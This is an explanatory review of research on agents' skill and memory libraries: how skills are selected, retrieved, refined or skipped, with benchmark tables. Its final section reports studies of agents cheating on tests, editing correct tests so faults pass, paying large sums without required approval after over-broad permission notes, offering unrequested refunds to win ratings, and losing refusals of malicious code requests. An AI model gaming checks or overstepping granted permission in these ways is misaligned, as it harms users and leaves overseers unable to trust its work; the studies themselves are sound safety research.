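Bad descriptions make similar skills harder to tell apart. *Skill++* (2026) reports that a new skill added to a library sometimes replaces a similar one that the task needs, and that sometimes several new skills crowd out the right one without resembling it. An audit of 85 newly added skills that a system had selected found 18 with descriptions that didn't match their contents, and all 18 descriptions overstated what the skill did. In these cases, the over-general trigger comes from the description, not the procedure. Clarifying names and descriptions cut selection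 errors from 200 to 62. Adding a meaningless suffix to make each name unique didn't help, so the new names had to be informative.

*Skills Know Their Neighbors* (2026) proposes listing both the requests that should select a skill and those that seem to fit it but belong to a similar skill. The shop's first cancellation skill could then include "not for orders that have already shipped". A model has to compare the skill with similar ones to write that exclusion, so a skill compiled from a single trace won't have it. An existing skill may also need a new exclusion whenever someone adds a similar skill.

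### Agents that open too few skills

Gemini opened almost every skill, but agents in other experiments opened too few. Liu, Chen and Zhang added up to 1,000 irrelevant skills to the ones that SkillsBench supplies and ran three open-weight models. The agents opened 73.6 percent of the relevant skills when there were no extra skills but 27.4 percent when there were 1,000, and in 51.6 percent of the runs with 1,000 extra skills they opened none. When they opened skills, 76 to 89 percent of their choices were correct, depending on the model. The share of tasks that an agent passed at least once in three attempts fell less sharply, from 51.6 to 38.6 percent.

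Han, Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in libraries of up to 30 skills. Most of the drop occurred between one skill and ten, and nearly all of it came from runs where the agent opened no skill. Wrong choices were rare and mostly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as one for software architecture. In both experiments, the researchers picked the extra skills at random or without regard to the task, so there were few close matches to confuse an agent.

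The three open-weight models could still recognize the relevant skills, picking 73.9 percent of them when their only job was to select from the same library of 1,000 extra skills. When Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the irrelevant descriptions with filler of about the same length on a subset of ten tasks, the share of relevant skills that agents opened rose from 18.3 to 63.3 percent, so the length of the list was not the main problem. They suggest that during a task, each description acts as another instruction to keep in mind ("use this when..."), which competes with the work.

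Telling the agent to plan which skills to use before starting helped only partly. In one run, the agent planned to open skills for a controller, vehicle dynamics and simulation metrics, but opened only the first and failed the task. A separate selection step, in which a model chose up to five skills from the results of an embedding search, worked better. With 1,000 extra skills in the library, this step raised the share of tasks passed from 38.6 to 52.8 percent and cut token use from about 1.97 million to 554,000 per run. But the agent can't use a skill that the selection step leaves out, even if it turns out to need that skill halfway through the task.

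Stronger models can miss many relevant skills and still complete almost as many tasks. On a subset of 37 tasks, the share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3 percent with no extra skills to 30.9 percent with 1,000 extra skills, but its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 percent.

### From supplied skills to retrieved ones

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made the conditions on SkillsBench more realistic one step at a time. They collected 34,198 public skills and ran 84 tasks three times in each condition. In the table, "curated" skills are those that come with the benchmark.

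| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Change from previous row (points) | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4% | – | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, loaded if the agent chooses | 51.2% | −4.2 | 31.6% |
| Curated skills among distractors | 43.5% | −7.7 | 33.7% |
| Agent searches the collection plus the curated skills | 40.1% | −3.4 | 26.7% |
| Agent searches the collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | −1.7 | 19.7% |
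| No skills | 35.4% | −3.0 | 20.5% |

Claude gained 20 points from curated skills when it had to load them, but only 3 when it had to rely on what it found in the public collection. More than half of that drop occurred while the curated skills were still directly available. Claude loaded all of the curated skills in 49 percent of runs when they were the only ones available, and in 31 percent when there were also distractors.

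Searching caused a further loss because the agent didn't always find the curated skills. A single embedding search placed 47.0 percent of them among its top five results. That rose to 65.5 percent when Claude could write its own queries, inspect the results and search again by keyword and by meaning. Keyword search alone found only 26.6 percent, even with repeated queries.

The last loss is small for Claude, but it matters most for reuse because in this case nobody had written a skill for the task. The curated skills are unusually specific. For a task about finding days with floods, they include the name of the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Public skills rarely match a task so closely, and Claude loaded at least one of them in only 16 percent of runs.

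Kimi K2.5 scored 2.0 points lower with public skills than with none, and Qwen3.5 scored 0.8 points lower. Liu, Ji and colleagues conclude that irrelevant skills can mislead weaker models. But each condition had 252 runs, so these drops amount to about five and two runs, and Claude's 3-point gain to about eight. The results are better evidence that the benefit nearly disappears than that public skills do harm.

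### Rewriting retrieved skills for the task

Liu, Ji and colleagues also tried to recover the lost benefit by having the agent rewrite the skills it had found. In task-specific refinement, the agent reads the task and the skills, attempts the task, judges its own result without seeing the official tests, and writes new skills from what it learned. These can combine parts of several old skills. On one programming task, for example, Claude had found a skill for splitting a model across processors and another for writing custom gradient functions, but loaded only the first and failed. After refinement, it had one skill that covered both, and it passed.

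When the collection included the curated skills, refinement raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1 to 48.2 percent, recovering 8.1 of the 11.1 points it had lost relative to its rate when those skills were supplied. Qwen3.5 improved from 26.7 to 30.8 percent, but Kimi K2.5 fell from 33.5 to 26.7, possibly because it misidentified which skills had been useful. Without the curated skills in the collection, Claude's rate hardly changed (38.4 to 37.9 percent), and the other two models gained 1.8 and 3.3 points.

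A second language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the retrieved skills covered each task. For Claude, the average was 4.01 with the curated skills in the collection and 3.49 without them. Refinement therefore seems to depend on having relevant material. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has no curated skills, the public collection covered the tasks well (4.02). Claude passed 57.7 percent of the tasks without skills, 61.4 percent with retrieved skills and 65.5 percent with refined ones.

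Some of these gains may come from extra practice, because an agent with refined skills benefits from an earlier attempt at the same task, while agents in the other conditions start fresh. A fairer comparison would let an agent without skills make a practice attempt and keep its notes. Refinement that didn't use the task avoided this problem, because the agent improved each skill separately on test requests it had made up. This kind of refinement raised Claude's pass rate by 1.9 points on both benchmarks when the collection had good coverage, and lowered it by 1.0 point on SkillsBench without the curated skills.

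## Learning when to leave a skill unused

Even a skill that matches the task may not help, because the model may do just as well without it. *Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs with and without access to skills on several benchmarks. Access improved the outcome in about 14 percent of the pairs, worsened it in about 8 percent and made no clear difference in the rest. Harmful uses of a skill were often close in meaning to helpful ones, so a better search would probably not have separated them, and an agent needs some other way to learn when a relevant skill is worth loading.

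### Running each task twice

SkillApt, the method in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, uses a record of past results to learn when to leave a skill unused. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, but the model and its skills stay fixed as the record grows. Like the filters in Groundworld, SkillApt acts after retrieval, deciding whether to load a skill that a search has already proposed.

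To build the record, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Terra on each task twice, once with the skill's text in the prompt and once without. They used ten skills for logic problems and ten for medical calculations, with 20 tasks per skill. For each skill, 12 tasks went into the record, and the other eight tested the decisions that SkillApt made from it. The results for the 240 recorded pairs were as follows.

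| | Right without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the skill | 204 | 23 |
| Wrong with the skill | 7 | 6 |

An agent that records only its runs with skills can overestimate how much they help. With skills, the model succeeded on 227 of 240 tasks, or 94.6 percent, but it also got 204 of those 227 right without them. The skills corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 7 correct ones, a net gain of 16 tasks, or 6.7 percentage points.

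### The decision rule

SkillApt uses past pairs of runs, one with the skill and one without. It gives each pair a value y, which is 1 if only the run with the skill was right, 0 if only the run without it was right, and 0.5 if both were right or both were wrong. The average over the 240 pairs is 0.533, barely above the 0.5 that would mean no net effect.

For a new task, SkillApt looks up similar tasks in the record for the same skill and the same model. It splits each question into words and pairs of neighboring words, and a fixed formula assigns each of these to one of 256 positions in a list of numbers. The cosine similarity between two questions' lists gives a weight w, with negative values set to 0. Similarity here means only shared wording. SkillApt takes the five most similar past tasks and computes

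p = (0.5 + Σ wⱼyⱼ) / (1 + Σ wⱼ).

It loads the skill if p is greater than 0.5 and otherwise leaves it unused.

Suppose the skill helped on one of the five past tasks, with a weight of 0.4, and hurt on another, with a weight of 0.2. The other three are ties with a total weight of 1. Then p = (0.5 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.5) / 2.6 ≈ 0.54, and the agent loads the skill. Swapping the first two weights lowers p to about 0.46, and the agent doesn't load it.

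Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives a simpler form of the rule:

p − 0.5 = Σ wⱼ(yⱼ − 0.5) / (1 + Σ wⱼ).

Ties add nothing to the numerator, so the agent loads the skill exactly when the helpful tasks among the five have more total weight than the harmful ones. If none of the five is harmful, one helpful task is enough, however weakly it resembles the current task. With no record, p is 0.5 and the agent leaves the skill unused. Unlike Minton's utility test, the rule ignores how much computation the skill uses, so a pair counts as a tie even if the skill doubled the number of tokens.

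### Equal success with fewer skills

The researchers compared several ways of deciding on the 160 test tasks. All but the first two in the table used the same record.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tasks where the agent loaded the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Never load | 81.9% | 0% |
| The model judges from the task and the skill's text | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| SkillApt | 91.3% | 26.3% |
| SkillApt's formula with results from assisted runs only | 91.3% | 99.4% |
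| Five past tasks chosen without regard to similarity | 89.4% | 25.0% |
| Written applicability boundaries | 85.6% | 33.1% |
| Logistic regression | 83.8% | 20.0% |

Always loading the skill would also have solved 91.3 percent. The skills helped on 18 test tasks and hurt on 3, so always loading them adds 15 successes to the total without skills. SkillApt also adds 15, because it loaded them on 15 of the 18 and none of the 3. It uses fewer tokens, though, averaging 1,189 per task compared with 1,823 for always loading. Building the record took about 642,000 tokens, so the agent would have to handle about 1,000 later tasks, or 50 per skill, to save that many.

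When only assisted runs are used, y is 1 for every success. The model succeeded on 94.6 percent of the recorded tasks with a skill, so the formula's output was to load one almost every time.

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, fitted one formula to the data from all 20 skills. It loaded the skill on only 4 of the 18 tasks where the skill corrected the answer. The data had 225 usable pairs, each described by 513 numbers. Not loading was the right decision in four fifths of the pairs, so a formula can be right most of the time and still miss most of the tasks where the skill would help.

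For the written boundaries, a model summarized the record as advice on when to use each skill and when to avoid it, and another model call used this advice to decide whether to use a skill. This was a reduced imitation of the method in *When Not to Imitate* (2026). Summaries were limited to 256 words, and 15 of the 20 reached the limit, so the test is weak evidence about the full system. *When Not to Imitate* does support the need for boundaries: it reports that in situations where a skill didn't apply, skills distilled from successes raised a measure of the model's preference for the wrong tool by 47 percent. *Skill-V* (2026) combines fixed checks of a skill's conditions with a model's judgment, and revises the conditions when results show that they were wrong.

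Ignoring similarity reduced the number of tasks solved by only three, a difference that could be due to chance. For 14 of the 20 skills, SkillApt made the same decision on all eight test tasks. It never loaded 12 of these skills and always loaded the other 2. It seems to have learned mainly which skills this model needs, and much less about when each skill applies.

A second test used 12 other skills and 240 new tasks. SkillApt solved 87.1 percent of the tasks, and the model solved 84.2 percent when it used its own judgment, a difference that could again be chance. On the medical tasks, loading the skill every time cut the number solved from 73 to 63 of 80. SkillApt avoided this loss because it had at most four past pairs for each medical skill, too little evidence for it to load any of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the original skills, however, SkillApt's gain over never loading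 was 5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. It also loaded the skill on all five tasks where doing so did harm.

### The right skill and a plausible wrong one

In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the model on 199 tasks in mathematics, logic and medical calculation under three conditions: with no skill, with the skill the benchmark lists for the task, and with the skill that ranked highest in a keyword search, excluding the listed one.

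| Skill in the prompt | Tasks solved | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | – | – | – |
| Right skill | 83.4% | 13 | 9 | 177 |
| Plausible wrong skill | 78.4% | 6 | 12 | 181 |

The 3-point drop with the wrong skill is not statistically significant (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 7-point loss to a 1-point gain). When the researchers ran the 12 spoiled tasks twice more in each condition, the wrong skill still did worse on six of them. Its most consistent effect was to increase token use, which it did in all 181 tasks where it made no difference to correctness. The right skill also increased token use in 176 of the 177 tasks where it made no difference to correctness.

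In these tasks, the model only had to give an answer. A wrong skill couldn't make it delete a file or send an email, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm an over-general trigger could do in an agent that can take such actions.

### Smaller skills

A skill that covers a whole task often contains steps that suit only that task. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better with smaller skills. One agent worked through each task as a whole and then wrote one skill, while the other divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill after each. The table gives average success for 11 models on three benchmarks: AppWorld, OfficeBench (office documents) and KramaBench (data analysis).

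| Agent | No skills | Skills as text | Skills as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

One AppWorld task was to order all the weightlifting benches in an Amazon cart. One agent wrote a single function for the whole task and kept the product's keyword as its default value. This is the same kind of over-general content as the fixed German tax rate in the invoice skill. The other agent wrote three functions, for logging in, filtering the cart and placing an order, none tied to a product.

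The worst result came from GPT-OSS-120B on AppWorld, where whole-task code cut its success rate from 27.3 to 1.0 percent. In 69 percent of tasks, it stopped within two steps because it called the retrieved function once and treated the task as complete. With subtask code, it stopped that early in 0.2 percent of tasks.

With two of the models, Feng and colleagues also gave the subtask skills to the whole-task agent. It scored 9.9 points higher on average than with its own skills, so the other agent's advantage didn't come only from the way it worked. However, both agents wrote skills whether or not they had solved the task, and 75 to 83 percent of the skills came from unsolved tasks. A system that learns only from verified successes might get better results from whole-task skills.

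### Scoring a skill without running it

Feng and colleagues propose a score to predict which skills will transfer, using only the skills' descriptions and the task instructions. Let c be the list of cosine similarities between a skill and each of N tasks.

- Specificity = Pr[max(c) ≥ cos(t, t′)], the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two random tasks t and t′ are to each other.
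- Abstractness = exp(H(softmax(c / 0.1))) / N. The softmax function turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and H is their entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal.
- Utility = specificity × abstractness.

If there are four tasks, a skill that is equally similar to all of them has an abstractness of 1. If its similarities are 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the first task gets 87 percent of the share and abstractness falls to about 0.42. A vague skill such as "complete the task carefully" might be equally similar to every task but not very similar to any of them, so its specificity would be low.

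Agents succeeded more often on tasks for which they had retrieved higher-scoring skills. Differences among the benchmarks could explain some of this, since KramaBench had both the highest scores and the highest success rates. Feng and colleagues therefore split each library at its median score and had the whole-task agent repeat the tasks with only one half. The table averages two models, and its first results column shows their success without skills.

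| Benchmark | No skills | Whole-task skills, high half | Whole-task skills, low half | Subtask skills, high half | Subtask skills, low half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 17.4% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 29.6% |
| OfficeBench | 37.7% | 30.3% | 26.0% | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| KramaBench | 42.3% | 38.3% | 36.9% | 46.7% | 45.8% |

The high-scoring half did better in all six comparisons, but most of the differences are small, and only the first is clearly distinguishable from statistical noise. Even the better half of the whole-task skills left the agent below its no-skill baseline on every benchmark. The agent can use the score to rank the skills in a library, but not to decide when to use none of them. It also can't use the score to find a wrong step, because two skills with the same description get the same score even if their instructions differ.

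### Loading part of a skill

*SkillLens* (Yu, Miao et al., 2026) lets an agent keep the useful part of a skill and drop the rest. It arranges skills in four layers, from general policies through strategies and procedures to single actions. The agent first tries the task without skills and stops if it is confident in its answer. Otherwise, SkillLens retrieves skills, follows links to related ones and discards clear mismatches. It loads skills that fit completely. If a skill fits only partly, a model works down through the layers and accepts, rewrites or skips each part, or splits it into smaller parts and judges those.

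Suppose the online shop's agent retrieves the cancellation skill for unshipped orders, but the lamp has already shipped. SkillLens could accept the step that looks up the order, rewrite "refund the customer at once" as "refund the customer when the parcel comes back", and skip the step that returns the lamp to warehouse stock.

Yu and colleagues report that success on ALFWorld rose from 45.00 percent without skills to 51.31 percent, compared with 47.14 percent for two other systems that revise their skills. The paper's results for the six task types imply 70 successes in 140 tasks, or 50 percent, so the gain may be closer to 5 points than 6. On MuLocbench, where a model must find the code responsible for a bug, the model's first guess named the right function in 43.68 percent of cases, up from 37.37 percent.

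The main benefit of selective rewriting was that it used fewer tokens, 16.4 million compared with 115.5 million for rewriting every part. It was slightly less accurate on the first guess than rewriting everything (45.26 percent), but did better when the model could make several guesses.

### What a deployed agent may lack

SkillApt needs to run the same task twice, once with the skill and once without, to find out whether the skill makes a difference. In normal use only one of these runs takes place, since a support agent, for example, can't refund the same lamp twice. When SkillApt leaves a skill unused, it gets no evidence of how the skill would have performed, so a few unlucky early results could keep a useful skill out of use until someone tests it separately. SkillApt also needs a reliable way to grade answers. Its benchmarks have known answers, but in customer support an error can go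 unreported because the customer didn't notice it.

Chen and colleagues run a simulated task twice from the same point, once with the skill and once without, and train the model to prefer the run that succeeds, or the shorter one if both do. On ALFWorld, this training cut an 8-billion-parameter model's skill calls from 2.55 to 0.44 per task. Access to skills had lowered the model's success rate by about 3 points before training, but afterward it scored 7.8 points higher than without skills. The method requires access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models rarely have. SkillLens doesn't retrain the model, but it needs tasks with correct answers to improve its skill library.

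Comparing one run with a skill to one run without it is also weak evidence of the skill's effect. In *SkillScaffold*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made two independent estimates of each skill's effect on a task. The estimates disagreed on whether the skill helped or hurt 23 percent of the time with one run per condition, and 16 percent of the time with eight. On average, skills helped on tasks the model could solve in only a minority of attempts without them, and hurt on tasks it could solve in most attempts. A record of which skills helped one model may therefore be wrong for a more capable successor.

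Designers who use such records to delete skills cannot tell from a difference of zero alone whether the model no longer needs the skill or fails both with and without it. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a published rule that removes a skill when it changes the score by less than 0.10. The rule removed 57.5 percent of the skills for tasks that the model failed both ways, although those skills might have been repairable. Wang and colleagues would remove a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it and the skill helps another model on the same task.

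## Stored procedures that produce behavior nobody intended

A bad skill usually makes an agent fail its task or waste tokens. But a stored procedure can also lead an agent to do something that neither its designers nor its users wanted, such as refunding a customer who never asked for a refund. Malicious skills are a separate problem because their authors intended the behavior.

### Misevolution in memory, tools and workflows

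Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to harmful or unwanted results. They found it in agents that retrain their own models and in agents that keep their models fixed but accumulate memory, tools or workflows.

In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software bugs for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had used. It then received 160 requests for malicious code. Including the strategies in its prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and raised the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

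The tool test used 25 pairs of similar tasks and eight models. In one pair, the agent first extracts an ordinary archive and may write a reusable tool to do it. It then extracts an archive that may contain a file whose path leads outside the intended folder, so an unsafe tool could overwrite a system file. On average, agents handled the later task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases. That total combines the 34.5 percent of cases in which the tool itself had a flaw and the 31 percent in which the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it. The main results don't include agents given only the later task, so they don't measure how often a tool written from scratch would have had the same flaw.

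In another example, the reuse is clearly at fault. An agent wrote a tool to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify a patient. Its fixed list of details to remove is a case of over-general content.

For workflows, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange calls to a model. After 20 rounds of optimization on ordinary programming problems, the best workflow had the model write three solutions and then combine or choose among them. On the malicious requests, this workflow lowered the refusal rate from 36.3 to 5.6 percent and raised the rate of harmful code from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. In one case, the selection step chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message simulating the contact.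 Choosing the more complete program is sensible if the agent should be writing the program at all, but the workflow has no step that checks this.

### Refunds that nobody requested

Shao and colleagues also studied agents that store each past case with the action taken and the feedback received. When a new request arrives, the agent retrieves similar cases to guide its response. In the customer-service example, the retrieved cases show that refunds earned high ratings, so the agent offers a refund to a customer who hasn't asked for one. The customer may be pleased, but the company loses money. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent pursues a high score while harming the interests the score was supposed to represent.

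They wrote 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven models. In one medical case, the agent only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The models never acted unsafely without the stored cases, but did so 71.8 percent of the time on average when given them. Telling the models to treat the cases as references and decide independently lowered the average to 51.4 percent.

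Because the researchers wrote these histories by hand, the test measures how models respond to a misleading history but not how often agents build one. A simulation with Qwen2.5-72B addressed this by letting a customer-service agent accumulate its own cases over 100 rounds, with a test of ten requests every ten rounds. The agent's behavior stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating.

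One rewarded mistake may therefore be enough to change an agent's behavior, whereas ACT-R would have needed many repetitions. But ten requests per test is a small sample, and the timing in the logs doesn't prove that this refund caused the change.

The comparison with no memory also leaves the role of the ratings unclear, because removing the memory removes both the past refunds and their ratings. If the agent had retrieved the same refunds with neutral ratings, it might still have offered refunds by repeating what it had done before.

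### Agents that repeat what they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studied this kind of repetition in three agents. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about health records, AgentDriver plans a car's path, and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on networked devices. Each agent retrieves similar past tasks, and the outputs it gave for them, as examples for the current task. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the new output resembled the stored one. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

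Similar questions often have similar answers, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that agents copy stored outputs. A stronger test with AgentDriver kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced their stored outputs with correct ones. The agent's performance immediately improved, which shows that errors in the stored outputs had been affecting new outputs. An agent that copies an error may also store the result, so later tasks can retrieve either the original error or the copy. When AgentDriver stored every output, the performance gap between the normal and corrected versions widened over time.

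Xiong and colleagues then tested rules for what to store and what to delete. One grader was a language model, and a stricter one compared outputs with known answers, as a stand-in for careful human review. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| Rule | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
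| Store every output | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Store outputs the language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Same, and delete records with poor results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Store outputs the strict grader approves | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Same, and delete records with poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that learned nothing new. The deletion rule removes a record if the agent has retrieved it more than *n* times and the average score of the resulting outputs is no higher than a threshold β. With *n* = 5 and β = 0.5, the rule would delete a record that led to two correct outputs in six uses, since its average score is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. Deletion helped all three agents when the grader was strict, but it hurt two of them when the language model was the grader, because a weak grader's scores can lead the rule to delete good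 records.

Deleting rarely used records as well cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 248, with accuracy at 42.9 percent. These results support selective storage, but only with a reliable grader. If the grader relied on customer ratings, the unreasonable refund would pass both the storage check and the deletion check.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An error can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with programming problems in which one test expects a wrong answer. An agent can pass that test only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

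Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7 percent of cases when working alone. In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' code. When the file included a cheat labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when the file contained only honest work. Copying fell when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 percent of the agents that saw one still cheated. Cheating rates varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

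The cheating also persisted on new tasks. Agents received a second problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work to look at. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those that had not.

Stored procedures seem to have played little part in this. The shared file contained code and labels, not a skill, and in the experiment that examined this, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. While an agent worked on the second problem, its context window still contained the first. In the closest test of a stored procedure, a fresh agent received the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. Among agents whose notes came from one that had seen an accepted cheat, 39 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Vaid leaves open whether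 an accepted cheat in a shared memory would have a lasting effect.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether experience from harmless tasks weakens an agent's refusals. They used both Agent Workflow Memory, the web-browsing system described earlier, and a system that keeps adding to its memory as it works. When given workflows from harmless tasks, all seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 50 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17 to 23 percent.

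To test whether the longer prompt alone caused this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of the same length. On the same benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 51 percent of the harmful requests with experience from the growing memory, but 38 percent with the extra instructions. This is good evidence that the content of the experience mattered. Workflows from ordinary tasks contain steps for completing the task but nothing about when to refuse. Adding records of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also refused some harmless requests.

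Skills learned from harmless tasks seem to do less damage when the later requests are harmless too. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) erased everything between tasks except the agent's skill library, then tested the library on ordinary requests. In most of their experiments, the earlier tasks included malicious ones, and agents caused harm in 13.1 percent of the later tasks on average. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the rate fell to 1.5 percent. However, a separate test of two agents found a rate of 16.0 percent with no malicious tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.5 percent.

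### One-time permission that becomes a standing rule

Ordinary requests can lead to harm if they hide a danger the agent would normally check for. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had agents do minor chores for a programmer, such as deleting a to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with a phrase such as "no need to check with me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. One note read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

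In a new session, the agent was given one of 200 simulated high-stakes tasks in which it should consult the user before acting. One task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The table shows how often each model acted without asking.

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
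| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish between writing a note that is broader than the user's permission and applying a note or transcript more broadly than its wording allows. A transcript contains the user's exact words, so the harm in the transcript cases must come from how the model applied them. When a model compared 599 notes with the original instructions, it rated 93 percent of the notes as broader.

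In another experiment, agents practiced on software where the code was correct but a test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. They often recorded this in their notes as a general procedure: if a test disagrees with the code, change the test. The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 cases, making the test correct and the code broken. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights.

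After ten practice sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the correct test in 82.3 percent of runs with its note, so that the test no longer detected the fault. It did so in 3.2 percent of runs without memory and 0.8 percent with transcripts. As in Soar, the agent had compiled a procedure from successes but left out the condition they depended on, which here was that the code was correct.

These notes also increased cheating on problems from ImpossibleBench, the collection that Vaid used. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 29 to 74 percent, though Claude Fable 5's hardly changed. Written notes can therefore carry cheating into new tasks, though they had little effect in Vaid's experiment. One possible reason for the difference is that Liang and colleagues' notes contained an explicit procedure built up over ten sessions.

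The researchers deliberately chose later tasks that the original permission or procedure didn't cover. Their results show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in normal use.

### Three explanations for one payment

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, warn that an agent may reuse a skill from one successful run in a situation it no longer fits, or act on a permission that has expired. In a hypothetical case that combines the two, a publisher's accounts agent receives a printing company's invoice with new bank details. It asks the finance director, who phones the company and tells the agent to pay only that invoice. The agent then saves a skill: "If an invoice has new bank details, update the supplier's record and pay." A month later, a fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details in another supplier's name, and the agent pays it without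 asking.

The skill may lack a condition. The original payment was right because the director had approved it, but the agent left out the approval when it wrote the skill. This can happen even if nothing is wrong with the agent's goals or with how the publisher rates its work.

A bad reward could lead to the same payment. If the publisher rates the agent on how quickly it pays invoices, asking the director lowers its score, so the agent has a reason to keep procedures that skip this step. The skill would then accurately reflect what the rating favored. In *Skill1*, Shi and colleagues use one reward for completing tasks to train the model to select, use and write skills. A mistake in that reward could affect all three, though they didn't test this.

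The model may also have learned the wrong goal during training, before it had any skills. If every training invoice was genuine, "pay every invoice" and "pay what the company owes" would have led to the same actions and rewards. The model could have learned either goal, and the difference would appear only when a false invoice arrived.

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn an unintended goal if pursuing that goal also earns the reward during training. AI researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In a 2022 experiment, Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

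Agents can also store a goal as text. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a user asked for speed on a single chore, and most of the resulting notes recorded speed as a lasting priority. These notes led agents to skip safety checks. The mistake resembles goal misgeneralization, but it is in the memory rather than the model's weights, so deleting the note can remove it.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

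The publisher could rerun the fraudulent invoice in a simulation, changing one thing at a time. If there were only one cause, the agent would probably behave as follows.

| Change | The skill lacks a condition | The reward favors the wrong act | The model has the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the skill | Asks the director | Asks the director | Pays |
| Add "get approval each time" to the skill | Asks the director | Asks, but may later learn to skip the step again | May still pay |
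| Empty the library and let the agent learn again with a rating that penalizes unapproved payments | May write the same faulty skill | Asks the director | Pays, at least at first |

In the last row, a better rating might not prevent the faulty skill, because the agent learned it from a payment the director had approved. There would be nothing to penalize until the agent used the skill without approval.

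Removing the skill shows whether it contributed to the payment, provided that the publisher repeats the test enough times to rule out chance. But the test can't distinguish a missing condition from a bad reward, since in both cases the agent asks the director once the skill is gone. It can also wrongly suggest that the model has the wrong goal, because an agent with a second note containing the same instruction will still pay without the skill.

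The opposite mistake is also possible, because a stored item may give the agent a new ability without changing its tendencies. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where experience turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. In up to 39 percent of these, depending on the model and benchmark, the experience had mainly helped the agent produce output in the right format. The agent may already have tended to comply with the harmful request but been unable to complete it. Removing the experience would then make the agent look safe again without changing that tendency.

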